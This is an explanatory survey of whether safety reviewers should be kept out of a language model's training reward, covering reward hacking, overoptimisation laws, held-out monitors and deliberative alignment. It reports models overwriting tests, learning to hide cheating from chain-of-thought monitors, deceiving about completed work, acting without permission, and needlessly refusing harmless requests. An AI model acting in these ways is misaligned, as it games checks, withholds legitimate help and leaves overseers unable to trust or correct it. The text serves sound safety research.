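# Keeping a safety reviewer outside the training reward

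## What it means to keep a safety reviewer outside the reward

Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning to change how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A safety reviewer is a separate model, classifier or person that judges whether an output or action is safe. Developers can add the reviewer's verdicts to the reward, so that the model learns to produce what the reviewer approves. Or they can keep the verdicts out of training and use them only to check the model's work, which makes the reviewer "held-out". Researchers disagree about which is better, largely because a measure tends to become less trustworthy once a model is trained to score well on it.

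### The training loop

Lambert (2025) describes the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracing it to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers first train a text predictor on many questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a reward model to the comparisons. A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number for how good the answer is. The model being trained then repeatedly generates several answers to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

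The mathematics is close to that of ordinary text prediction. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the update has the same form as in training on example texts, except that each generated answer counts in proportion to its reward. For a prompt x and an answer y, the parameters θ move in the direction

R(x, y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

where R is the reward and πθ(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y. Many recent methods first subtract the average reward of all the answers to the same prompt. Answers above the average then become more likely and answers below it less likely. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a method of this family on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each step took 16 prompts with 16 answers apiece, and a run in their coding environment lasted 400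 steps, so the reward scored about 100,000 answers.

The formula contains only R and has no term for what the developers wanted. Wong and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 3.0 points for code that passed its tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and they left a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests. The model learned to use the loophole even though no prompt suggested it. Earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and it is one of the things developers want a reviewer to catch.

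### Graders, guard models and probes

A grader is any procedure that assigns a score to an output, and a reward model is one kind of grader. OpenAI lists exact string checks, text similarity measures, other language models and code, each returning a grade between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is winding down, summarizes the training loop as "sample, grade, update" and includes safety among the qualities a grader can encode. A developer who uses a grader to score safety in this loop has put a safety reviewer inside the reward, whatever the grader is called.

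A guard model is a language model trained to sort prompts and responses by safety. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) released a family of guard models that label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. One version judges a whole text, while another labels a response piece by piece as the model writes it. The team demonstrated the whole-text version as a feedback signal in reinforcement learning, which puts it inside the training reward. They demonstrated the piece-by-piece version outside the reward, as a live filter that works without retraining the model it checks.

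A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses them. If the probe's score is above a set threshold, it can trigger a protective step in place of the normal reply. Probes need little extra compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

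### Where a verdict can go

Whether a reviewer counts as held out depends on one test: does any update to the model depend on its verdict?

| Where the verdict goes | What it changes | Does an update depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | The score of an output in training | Yes |
| The training data | Which examples the model learns from | Yes |
| The choice of model version | Which finished model the developers keep | Not within that run |
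| The release decision | Whether one output goes out | No, unless developers later train on the results |
| A person | What somebody knows about the model | No, unless that person changes the reward or the data |

A reviewer can also influence training through the choice of data, which is easy to overlook. If a developer deletes every answer the reviewer flags, the model learns only from answers the reviewer passed, even though no penalty was added to the reward. Wong and colleagues therefore count dropping an example as a training intervention, along with giving a negative reward.

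Using a reviewer to choose among finished models is a borderline case. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an idealised calculation in which only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and starts again with another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned, because aligned passes (0.1 × 0.9) and misaligned passes (0.9 × 0.1) are equally likely. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects the figure to stay near 10%, because he assumes that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. This second figure is his guess about how training would go and doesn't follow from the calculation. He also concedes that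 real developers use test results to decide what to try next. The verdict then shapes later updates, though more slowly and through people's decisions. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects any general rule that training on such a check is worse, but grants that what developers leave out of training determines their ability to measure alignment.

Held-out data is also different from a held-out reviewer. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), one frozen judge helps to set the reward, and the researchers pick the model version with the highest reward on examples kept out of training. Those examples are new to the model, but the judge is the same one used in training, so its good scores are weak evidence of whether the model has learned to suit that particular judge. The researchers therefore evaluate the chosen version with three other monitors, which had no part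 in the reward.

The test concerns what happened, not what the developers intended. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, to the oversight signal in training. The errors affected several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and one went unnoticed for a long time. If a developer can miss such a leak, an outsider could not be expected to find one without records. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers keep a running document of what a system optimises for and how that changes. This document would let an outsider apply the test, provided it listed the data filters as well as the reward.

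### Two designs with safety inside the reward

Two well-known designs from 2023 and 2024 take the opposite course and train on safety judgments directly.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings, together with safe-or-unsafe labels, trained a separate cost model, whose output is positive for an unsafe answer and negative for a safe one. Training then raises the average reward while holding the average cost below a limit. To do this, the algorithm maximises reward − λ · cost, raising λ when the average cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the average cost is within the limit. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either safety or helpfulness, and the moderate ones still did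 worse than the adjusted weight.

After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Crowdworkers labeled the responses, so the figure doesn't depend on the cost model's own judgments. However, the limit applies only to the average across answers. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to be safe, but they replaced that requirement because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee it. A model can therefore meet the limit and still occasionally give a harmful answer, whereas a reviewer at release examines each answer individually.

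The rule-based rewards of Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start from a written policy. The OpenAI researchers broke the policy into simple statements about an answer, for instance that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A grader, here a fixed language model, estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of those probabilities joins the score from a reward model that knows only about helpfulness:

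total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4. In a human evaluation, the model trained with rule-based rewards avoided disallowed content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of the requests it should have answered. A model trained on human safety labels was safer, avoiding disallowed content in 100% of cases, but it refused far more harmless requests and answered only 84.7% of those it should have answered.

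Mu and colleagues measured safety with the same rules they had used in training, and they acknowledge that errors in the rules could affect both the training and the measurement. They also used a moderation model, which had already helped to choose the training prompts, and Llama Guard 2, a guard model with no described role in training. On unsafe prompts from a public collection of conversations, the rules rated 96.0% of the trained model's answers as safe, the moderation model 95.9% and Llama Guard 95.2%. For the model trained for helpfulness alone, the figures were 69.3% by the rules and 85.7% by Llama Guard. The improvement is therefore about 27 points when measured by the rules and under 10 when measured by Llama Guard. This gap is more likely to exist because Llama Guard was more lenient from the start than because the model learned to satisfy the rules, since the model trained on human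 labels shows almost exactly the same gap.

### Three answers, two arrangements

Suppose that a model gives three answers to one prompt, and that a reviewer estimates how likely each is to be unsafe.

| Answer | Reward | Probability of being unsafe | Reward minus that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

With the reviewer outside the reward, training uses only the reward column. The average there is 0.67, so A is 0.23 above it, B is barely above it and C is well below. The update makes answers like A more likely. At release, a reviewer that blocks any answer with a probability above 0.5 stops A. If the probability is used as a penalty during training, the last column becomes the reward. Its average is 0.35, and training favours B, which is 0.25 above it. A is 0.25 below the average, and C is equal to it, so the update doesn't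 push C in either direction.

Penalizing the model in training when the reviewer objects is attractive because the model itself learns to produce the answer everybody wanted. If the reviewer stays outside the reward, the model gets steadily better at writing answers that the reviewer must block, and the user waits for a replacement or gets a refusal. More unsafe drafts also get past the reviewer as the model writes more of them. If training raises the unsafe share of drafts from 10% to 50% and the reviewer still catches 90% of those, the unsafe drafts that get through rise from 1% to 5% of all drafts.

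Suppose another answer, D, is as unsafe as A and has the same reward of 0.9, but the reviewer wrongly scores it at 0.1. The penalty leaves D with 0.8, more than B, so training pushes the model toward the reviewer's mistake. With the reviewer outside, D still gets past the release check, but its reward equals A's, so training doesn't favor D over A. Keeping the reviewer outside only avoids selecting for its mistakes and doesn't correct them. The penalty also teaches the model to avoid the kinds of harmless answers that the reviewer wrongly flags, because a harmless answer scored at 0.6 loses most of its reward.

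*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes much the same trade-off. Training on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the behaviour developers want, can help produce that behaviour, but it also partly optimises for misbehaviour the proxy doesn't detect. The essay tentatively favours more openness to such training.

### Watching a training run and checking deployed outputs

Wong and colleagues study reviewers that watch for reward hacking during a training run, as the model changes from step to step. Their reviewers' verdicts feed back into training. A reviewer could instead alert the engineers, who might stop the run and repair the scoring procedure. Its verdict would then not directly affect any update, though it would still have some influence on the next run through the repair.

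The probes of Kramár and colleagues work after training, on a deployed model. They check users' requests for signs of cyber misuse before the model produces any harmful reply, and the researchers leave probes on the model's outputs to future work. During deployment, the model's parameters don't change between requests, but users may try to get past the reviewer.

Developers can use the same reviewer to reward a model in training and to check its responses for safety. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a single judge's probability serves as the training reward and as an input to the gate that handles the model's responses. The model therefore has a whole training run to learn what the judge lets through before the gate operates. For this reason, the paper uses a second judge to check the trained model, and warns that a judge similar to the first can share its blind spot.

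## The case for keeping the reviewer out of training

People who want to keep safety reviewers out of training mostly start from the observation that a model rewarded for scoring well with a reviewer gets better at whatever earns a high score, and some high scores come from the reviewer's mistakes.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects several statements of this position, although the essay leans toward the opposite view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He meant that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output X by some method M, and researchers study M with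 a technique T. Mowshowitz says to train only on X, because researchers need T to find out when the model is misbehaving, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

Taken literally, this rule forbids training on probes or on monitors that read the chain of thought, but it allows training on a judge of finished outputs. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to training on output judges too. He argues that rewarding outputs that look good also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and that the remaining problems are harder to find and fix. A developer doesn't need to reject all such training to hold out an output reviewer, only to believe that some judgments should stay out of training.

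### How selection favours errors

Suppose a reviewer's score for an output is the output's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An output that scores 2 then has an expected quality of only 1, because quality and error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both means are 0, it reduces to:

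expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

A score of 2 implies an expected quality of 1.6 if the reviewer is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.25, but 0.5 if the reviewer is poor, with an error variance of 3.

The error also grows as the selection gets stronger. The table below shows this for a developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, with the variances again set to 1.

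| Answers to choose from | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The reviewer is the same in every row, and its average error over all answers is 0, so a developer who tested it on ordinary answers would find no bias. Yet it overrates the highest-scoring answer out of 1,000 by 2.29. Reinforcement learning goes further than picking the top answer, because each update makes the kinds of answers the reviewer overrates more common in the next batch.

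The example involves no training, so the argument also applies to some uses of a held-out reviewer. If a developer has the model write a hundred drafts and releases the one the reviewer likes best, this selects for the reviewer's errors even though its verdicts don't affect training. Blocking a single bad draft selects for them much less.

In the table, quality still rises with the score, but half as fast. A supporter of training on the reviewer could reasonably reply that half the benefit is worth having. The case against such training is much stronger if true quality eventually falls.

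### Why true quality can rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI in 2022, measured this with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment and called it the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of those comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. The gold model's score then showed how much true quality had changed:

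best-of-N selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, set to 0 for the starting model. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. That divergence is the average, over answers from the optimised model, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the optimised model divided by its probability under the starting model. α sets how fast true quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

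For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so points on the curve can be converted into numbers of answers. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality R peaks at 1 when d = α/2β = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, R drops to 0.75, the same quality as choosing from six answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends down more gently because log d grows more slowly than d. Gao and colleagues think the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

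Early in optimisation, many changes to an answer raise both the proxy's score and the true quality, such as addressing the question the user asked. As the model uses these up, more of the remaining gains in score come from things that the proxy overvalues. That explains why the rise in quality slows but not why it reverses. As Gao and colleagues point out, independent error of the kind in the table would leave quality rising forever, so either the errors follow some other distribution or another mechanism is involved. One plausible mechanism is that the proxy has learned a pattern that holds for ordinary answers but fails for extreme ones. For instance, a reviewer may have learned that cautious wording goes with safe answers. A model optimised hard enough for cautious wording will bury useful answers in warnings, and it may learn that adding a warning gets a dangerous answer approved.

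Proxies trained on more data were less prone to overoptimisation. Larger language models didn't overoptimise more than smaller ones. A 6-billion-parameter model and a 1.2-billion-parameter one reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points. Gao and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. This had a similar effect on true quality to stopping the run early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

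The most convincing evidence for the best-of-N curve is that Gao and colleagues chose its formula using data with N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. However, the gold model is itself a reward model, so its scores may differ from people's judgments. The experiment also measured the general quality of answers, not their safety.

Later work also finds that true quality rises and then falls, but the exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train on preference comparisons without building a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences between answers as the measure of true quality. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fits about equally well.

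Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. They prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed (the square of d), M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit grows in proportion to d, which fits the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. Once K passes the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and it raises it slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million roughly doubles the logarithm, so the limit rises by about 41%. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution,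 which real answers surely violate, but the formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons very closely.

These results support limiting how hard developers train on a proxy, but not banning the practice, since a developer who stops when true quality peaks does better than one who never starts. The developer can't find that peak from the proxy's score, which keeps rising after true quality begins to fall. Gao and colleagues could detect the decline only because they had a gold model that was not part of the reward.

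### Why some test has to stay unused

Once developers have trained a model to raise a reviewer's score, a high score is only weak evidence that the model behaves well. The model may have earned it through good behavior or by learning the reviewer's blind spots. To tell which, developers need a measurement that training hasn't already pushed upward.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, considers it "very important" that there be "SOME held-out test set." He argues that developers should not train on that test or anything remotely like it, so that they can make a decent case that the model hasn't learned to fool it. He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate, although he sees no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but never on the chain of thought. He would like to have several such tests.

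This demand is weaker than Mowshowitz's and harder to reject. Developers could train on many reviewers as long as they held out at least one different enough not to share the others' blind spots. Training might still change how well the held-out reviewer works, but that is a separate empirical question.

Another commenter makes much the same demand, arguing that a held-out test is what lets developers know whether good behaviour was a likelier result than hidden misbehaviour. The essay's author partly disagrees. He argues that developers can also judge which result is likelier by thinking through the training method, and that parents don't usually avoid teaching a child something just to test whether the rest of the upbringing worked, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. The commenter has the stronger case as a matter of evidence, because two people with opposite intuitions about a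 training method need some way to find out who is correct.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose that it wrongly passes 10% of bad models, and that a developer keeps changing the training method and testing again. If ten bad models are tested and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The essay quotes the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that a model should get more scrutiny the more rounds of adjustment it has gone through, much as statisticians correct for making many comparisons. He also suggests keeping some tools that developers never train against, and aborting the whole process if any of them raises an alarm.

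Developers can spoil such a test without knowing it. Writing about the technical errors that exposed Claude's chain of thought to the training signal, Redwood Research warns that there are many ways for developers to accidentally apply training pressure to something they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations can then leave them "radically misled."

### Audits and decisions outside the optimiser

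The same problem appears when the reward comes from an ordinary program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, instead of a learned judge. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes one such case, in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises and evaluation results fall, Verma advises looking at the separate components of the reward and running a behavioural audit, which means checking what the model does as well as what it scores. Audits also need care, since the ranking in one evaluation Verma describes changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

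*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) argues that the final decision should also be made outside the system that pursues the score. In the paper, an agent running on GPT-5.5 tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The agent received a single score pooled over all world regions. A separate process monitored the run, sent the evidence to a judge and could act after the agent had stopped.

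In the clearest run, the agent produced two serious candidates with nearly identical scores.

| Candidate | Global score | Change in the boreal regions' score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The difference in global score is within the noise. But the aggressive candidate made predictions much worse for boreal forests, which do burn, and improvements elsewhere hid the damage in the average. The outside process rejected the top scorer. In other runs, it reopened searches that the agent had tried to end. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that instructions in the agent's prompt could not have done either job, because a prompt has no effect once the agent has finished.

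The judge's advantage came from standing outside and looking at the regions separately. It used the same language model as the agent, so it wasn't smarter, and an outside judge that read only the global score would have picked the aggressive candidate. A safety reviewer would similarly need to look at evidence that the reward leaves out. The study is little more than a demonstration, because the main result rests on one clean run and the agent was searching for a better formula rather than being trained with reinforcement learning.

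### An outside judge in a training experiment

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards with an outside judge's verdicts in training runs. They trained Qwen3-VL, an open family of models that read images and text, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model saw an image and a question and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The outside judge was a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its verdicts never entered the reward in these safety experiments.

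The researchers tried three rewards. The simplest used only the request's risk label and whether the answer contained a refusal. For a risky request, it gave 3 points for refusing and −3 for answering. For a harmless one, it gave 1.5 points for answering and −1.5 for refusing. Under this reward, refusing has the higher expected score whenever the model's estimated probability that a request is risky is above one in three. Compared with answering, refusing at a probability p of risk has an expected gain of 6p from risky requests and an expected loss of 3(1 − p) from harmless ones, which are equal at p = 1/3. An answer-aware reward added points for sharing words with a reference answer. An evidence-aware reward also used keyword matching to add points for naming things in the image and subtract points for unsupported words.

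Yao and colleagues call an answer reward hacking if the judge finds, for example, that it ignores the question, refuses without need or collapses into a stock refusal. The reward hacking rate is the share of such answers. On test sets without ambiguous requests, the rates were:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
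| Evidence-aware, by keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Under the outcome-only reward, adding ambiguous requests raised the smallest model's rate to 48.1%. On those requests, the reward was higher for refusing than for answering, whatever the image showed.

The judge also scored each trained model's answers from 0 to 10 against those of the same model before reinforcement learning. Under the outcome-only reward, the smallest model's average fell by 0.98 points while its reward rose. The largest model's average fell by 0.64, and 54.9% of its answers got worse. The 54.9% includes any drop in score, however small, so it isn't a rate of hacking. With the answer-aware reward, the largest model improved by 0.22 points on average, but 26.4% of its answers got worse.

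To find out whether training had caused the failures, Yao and colleagues also computed a newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among answers that the reward scored higher than the earlier model's answer to the same question. In several settings, this rate exceeded the overall hacking rate. That doesn't quite prove that training caused the hacking, because the earlier model's answers might have involved hacking too. The direct before-and-after scores are better evidence of harm.

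The evidence-aware results are the most relevant to reviewers. This reward included an extra check, yet the hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with the answer-aware reward. A model could earn the reward for this check by naming objects, whether or not its answer made sense of the image. No single comparison is strong, because 2.2 points is only about seven of the 320 test answers, but the rate was higher at all four model sizes. On chart questions, the 235-billion-parameter model did the visual check instead, and adding that check to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. A better checker inside the reward may help, but this result is weaker as an outside test because the same judge model had helped set the reward.

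The outside judge was a model, and no large panel of people checked its labels. It also saw the risk label and a reference answer, which a reviewer at release wouldn't have. A held-out reviewer can find only the kinds of failure it has been asked to look for. Most of the behaviour in the outcome-only runs was excessive refusal, and a reviewer looking only for unsafe content would have passed every needless refusal.

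### Detecting bad behaviour without correcting it

A held-out reviewer can detect bad behaviour, but it doesn't teach the model to stop. Srinivasan and Paragiri acknowledge a similar limit in their system, which controls which candidate is chosen but doesn't produce any. In one run it forced the agent to keep searching, but the run still ended with the original model being kept.

The developers therefore decide what to do after an alarm. They can discard the model, return to an earlier version or repair the reward. Repair works well when the fault is specific. If a model is overwriting the tests that grade its code, engineers can make the tests impossible to overwrite, so that further training no longer rewards the attempt. The model then learns better behaviour from the corrected reward, without training on the reviewer's verdicts.

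Many safety failures have no such loophole to close. If a model's answers are subtly manipulative, there may be no faulty code to fix, and the only practical remedy may be to base the reward on someone's judgment of which answers are manipulative. That puts a safety reviewer back inside the reward, so the developer needs a different reviewer to check the result.

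## The case for training on the reviewer's verdicts, wholly or in part

People who favour training on safety judgments think developers have never had another practical way to teach good behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all training pushes a model toward some proxy for the desired behaviour, so the question is which proxies to use. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its activations, because only experiments can show which signals are dangerous to train on. He adds that developers may learn things from activations that they can't learn from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training.

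### The record so far

The essay begins with what training on proxies has already achieved. Developers routinely reward models for outputs that a person or an AI judge likes, and in the essay's view the resulting models are helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts.

One of his examples is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers prompt a model to give harmful answers, have it criticise and revise each one according to a written principle, and then train it on the revisions. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a reward model scores as helpful, honest and harmless. The reward model learns what is harmless from an AI judge's comparisons, so the judge's safety verdicts directly shape the reward.

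The author admits exceptions. Models oversell unfinished work, play down problems in it and cheat on tasks. He expects that training these faults out will more often produce models that do what users intend than models that hide their aims. But much of the evidence that current models behave well comes from outputs that look good, which developers trained the models to produce.

Recent experience is also mixed. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hasn't published which signals it trained the model on, so the case isn't clear evidence against training on proxies. It does show that a developer with years of practice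 can still produce a model that behaves worse than its last one.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

The essay accepts that a penalty can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour, but claims that this depends on the setup.

He discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model cheated on coding tasks. Researchers penalised the model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought, and it learned to cheat without mentioning it there. In a comment the essay cites, Josh Levy points out that the monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its code edits, so the model could keep the reward for cheating and avoid the penalty just by changing its reasoning. If the monitor had also seen the edits, the model would have needed to disguise the cheating in both places, and solving the problem honestly might have been easier to learn.

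The same reasoning favours training on several different reviewers at once. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the ways a model could misbehave. If their blind spots are independent, two reviewers together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%, but if their blind spots are identical, three still miss 20%.

Even 0.8% would offer little protection if training easily led the model to the remaining misbehaviour, so the essay's argument also depends on how hard that misbehaviour is to reach. Training changes a model in small steps, and misbehaviour that every reviewer misses may be far from what the model currently does, while honest behaviour is close. The essay cites a few experiments in which accurate detectors or combinations of monitors gave encouraging results, but its author still wants developers to test each new setup for safety.

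Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a problem for models that keep learning over long periods. Strong training against a fixed judge will probably teach the model to fool it, while weak training may not keep up as other learning carries the model away from good behaviour. The essay's author replies that drift and correction could settle into a stable cycle, especially with several judges. He is only moderately optimistic, and the essay offers no long-running experiment to support the idea.

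### Teaching a principle instead of punishing an instance

A penalty makes one output less likely, but the model gets no explanation of what was wrong with it. To get more out of each detection, the essay suggests having the judge also describe the misbehaviour in words, at several levels from the specific act to the general kind. The developers would then turn these descriptions into principles that cover the whole class, including versions the judge would miss, and train the model to reason from those principles.

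Suppose a model reports that its code passed a test it never ran. A penalty would target that report and others like it. A principle against claiming work the model hasn't done would also cover false claims about a literature search or a safety inspection. The essay's author thinks training on the principle is less likely to teach concealment than a penalty alone, though the advantage depends on the model applying the principle to cases it wasn't trained on.

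The essay lists other responses to misbehaviour. In one, developers show the model the checking program's result and ask it to reflect on how it could have served the user better and what tricks might have fooled the checker. A copy of the model that can read this reflection then writes a better answer, and the original learns to give that answer without reading the reflection. In another, inoculation prompting, developers need no detector. They add an explicit request for the misbehaviour to the training prompt, so that the model links the misbehaviour to the request instead of learning it as a general habit. The author finds it a little "sketchy" to invite more misbehaviour during training.

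A newer method uses a monitor's verdicts without lowering the reward. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from attempts that the monitor flags, but confine that learning to a designated set of parameters, which they delete after training. Deleting them can also remove hacks the monitor missed, perhaps because the model learned similar hacks in the same parameters. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors. The monitor isn't held out, since its verdicts determine which parameters change, but evading it earns the model no extra reward.

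The essay doesn't support using such methods on every fault. It favors training out careless work and reward hacking more than scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. It says developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

### Knowing whether the training worked

The essay says that keeping some detectors for evaluation only may be very important. It also says that, with enough variety, developers could plausibly train on all of them and be much more likely to get good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour. The commenters who want a held-out test strongly object to the second claim.

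One commenter thinks the essay gets the burden of proof backwards. If developers trained hard against a new detector of dangerous aims and it then stopped finding any, the obvious explanation would be that the aims were still there and the detector no longer picked them up. The commenter thinks developers who give up every held-out measure should admit that they are in a desperate situation, and worries that companies will keep using whatever improves their products until somebody proves that it does damage.

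The author agrees that people who train on proxies should show that their setup avoids the known pitfalls. But he thinks it might be worth evaluating models with signals closer to the training signals if that lets developers train out much more bad behaviour. He reasons that a model may not learn to reason well in high-stakes situations if its training never comes near them.

Holding signals out does have this drawback, and the commenters have no easy answer to it. But developers who made the trade he describes still wouldn't know whether they had gained from it.

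### Fewer faults to catch

Correcting a known fault in the model, instead of blocking it each time it recurs, can also leave fewer failures for a reviewer to miss. The testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking across 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At those rates, a reviewer would face 80 hacks in 10,000 attempts from the first model and 6,280 from the second. If it caught 90% of them, it would miss 8 from the first and 628 from the second. Gray Swan's figures don't show how each company trained its model, so they illustrate the value of a well-behaved model but not of training on a reviewer's verdicts.

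Safety training could also save money, because developers pay for it once per model but pay for review every time the model runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. Training saves money only if developers then review less, and they would be unwise to do that just because the reviewer they trained on had stopped objecting.

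### Deliberative alignment

The main example of teaching a model the rules directly is deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method. The developers write a safety specification, which sets out how the model should handle different kinds of request. Then, as the essay describes it, training has two stages:

1. A copy of the model receives the relevant parts of the specification and instructions to reason about them. It writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the developers keep the examples that follow the specification. The model then learns to produce the same reasoning and answers without those instructions.
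2. In reinforcement learning, a judge rewards answers that follow the specification. In the original version of the method, the judge doesn't see the model's chain of thought.

This approach is attractive because the model can apply a rule to a request no one anticipated. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives a similar reason for optimism about reasoning models, which can use their reasoning to follow specific guidelines.

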